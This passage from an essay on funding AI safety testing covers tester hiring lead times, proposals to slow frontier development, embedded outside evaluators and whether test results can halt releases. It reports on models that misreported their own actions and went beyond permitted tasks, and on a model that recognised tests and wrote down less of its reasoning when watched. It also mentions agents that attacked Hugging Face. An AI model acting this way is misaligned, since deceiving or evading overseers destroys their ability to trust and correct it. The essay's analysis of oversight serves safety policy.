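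If hiring and training more testers takes six months and confirming a speed-up takes three, a developer that waits for confirmation would get its new testers nine months after the speed-up began. At 27 points a year, its models would have gained 20 points by then. Even if it started hiring the day the speed-up began, they would gain 13.5 points before the testers were ready, more than three times the buffer. To have the testers ready in time, the developer has to start hiring before the speed-up, while the evidence still fits steady growth.

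An organization can still spread its purchases over time. Signing an access agreement or vetting a list of experts costs little and removes some of the longest waits. Large developers can also reassign people they already employ. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and that over 100 more will follow, including leaders of its capabilities work. A company could train such people beforehand and reassign them when needed. A government institute has no capabilities researchers to move, so it needs more of its staff in place from the start.

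### Slowing development instead

A developer can also ease its testing schedule by slowing down. In the running example, going from the fast pace to the steady one cuts testing from 15 rounds a year to 5.

Amodei proposed this for the whole industry in his September essay. He argued that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because of its growing role in building new AI, and that the agents that attacked Hugging Face could have done catastrophic damage if they had been more capable. He wants training to continue, but with companies taking enough time to align and safeguard their models and outside evaluators confirming that they have. His plan starts with embedded evaluators at every frontier company, followed by common safety standards and limits on the pace of progress in democratic countries, and then an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments.

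Amodei thinks calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense, because researchers couldn't have learned much about dangerous AI from models that were too weak to deceive anyone or act on their own. Today's models give them plenty to study. He believes an extra year or two, if companies used it for alignment research, could greatly reduce the risk. On this view, a slowdown still requires a safety budget, because somebody has to pay for that research.

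Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Anthropic's main rivals backed the plan, but that President Trump refused, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and that China's *Global Times* called it an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. Amodei himself says that companies would find some useful forms of coordination legally difficult without government support.

Elon Musk of SpaceXAI supported the proposal but said that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could keep new capabilities from the public, as Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports. Withholding capabilities would reduce the cost of monitoring customers, but tests would need to be just as frequent because the models inside the companies would be improving as fast as before.

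Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, and outlined a law that would include mandatory testing and limits on AI self-improvement. Anthropic also delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks. Six weeks of progress adds 1.6 ECI points at the steady pace and 3.1 at the fast one, so the delay gives safety staff time for roughly one more round of testing. If progress then resumes at its earlier pace, they will need as many rounds a year as before.

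Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that AI safety experts say the CEO's plan wouldn't stop the most dangerous advances, and that Representative Greg Casar wants to ban superintelligent AI outright. Fist and Khan worry instead that slowing down could delay new medicines and other large benefits. Spending on testing has no comparable side effect, which is a reason to fund it generously before asking for a slower pace.

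Embedded evaluators are useful however fast capabilities grow. They can see unreleased models, so they could check whether the conditions for a budget trigger have been met. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, though it can require narrow redactions, which METR may publicly dispute. The evaluators don't have access to customer data or the models' architecture. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz calls the original commitment excellent but thinks the evaluators get less access than an employee does.

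The team is also small. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab", and that the real test is whether their number grows with the models' capability. At $100 an hour, six people cost about $1.2 million a year and 18 would cost $3.6 million, which METR's donors would have to provide.

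### Whether a test can stop a release

More testing achieves little if nobody acts on the results. Suppose there is a 60% chance that a developer's tests will reveal a dangerous flaw, and a 30% chance that managers will then hold the model back. The developer would stop 18% of dangerous releases. Spending enough on tests to raise the first figure to 80% would increase that share to 24%. Raising the second figure to 60% instead would increase it to 36%, and might not require any of the testing budget.

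OpenAI has shown that a test can stop a release. On 28 September it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) says that in some tests the model didn't accurately report what it had done, and that it tended to go beyond the tasks it was allowed to do. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* adds that the model did worse than the previous one on two safety evaluations, and calls the decision rare for a major developer.

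80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (2026) describes a different outcome for another Astra model. OpenAI had paused its biggest training run for a few weeks to improve security and run more tests. The testers found the model could tell about half the time that it was being tested, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told someone was reading it. They told OpenAI they couldn't say whether the model was safe, and the company released it anyway.

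The two cases suggest that a clear failure is easier to act on than an inconclusive result. Inconclusive results may become more common as models get better at recognising tests, so a developer should decide beforehand how to respond to them. Competition makes that harder. 80,000 Hours notes that OpenAI's 2025 safety framework allowed it to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without similar safeguards.

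Amodei's proposed law would let regulators block a release, a training run or internal use if the risk was unacceptable. Mowshowitz supports compulsory testing but doubts that it would come with any real enforcement power, and thinks Anthropic should explain how to provide it.

The objection applies less to monitoring. Anthropic's automated screening can block an agent's action within seconds, without postponing a launch. Test results can also lead to less drastic responses than a delay, such as removing a model's access to certain tools. But I would want to know who can block a release before paying for a tenth round of pre-release tests.

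### Questions for judging a budget

- How many rounds of testing does the budget pay for, and how many would fast growth require?
- Does the growth estimate include unreleased models, and can the tests used for it still tell strong models apart?
- How much worse does the developer think a missing round is than an unused one, and who would bear the damage?
- How long would it take to double the number of testers, and what has the developer already done to shorten that time?
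- Which purchases will still be useful in a year if models improve twice as fast as expected?
- Who can spend the reserve, and what evidence do they need?
- If the amount of AI activity doubled next month, what would people stop checking?
- Who can delay a model that fails its tests, and what happens if the results are inconclusive?
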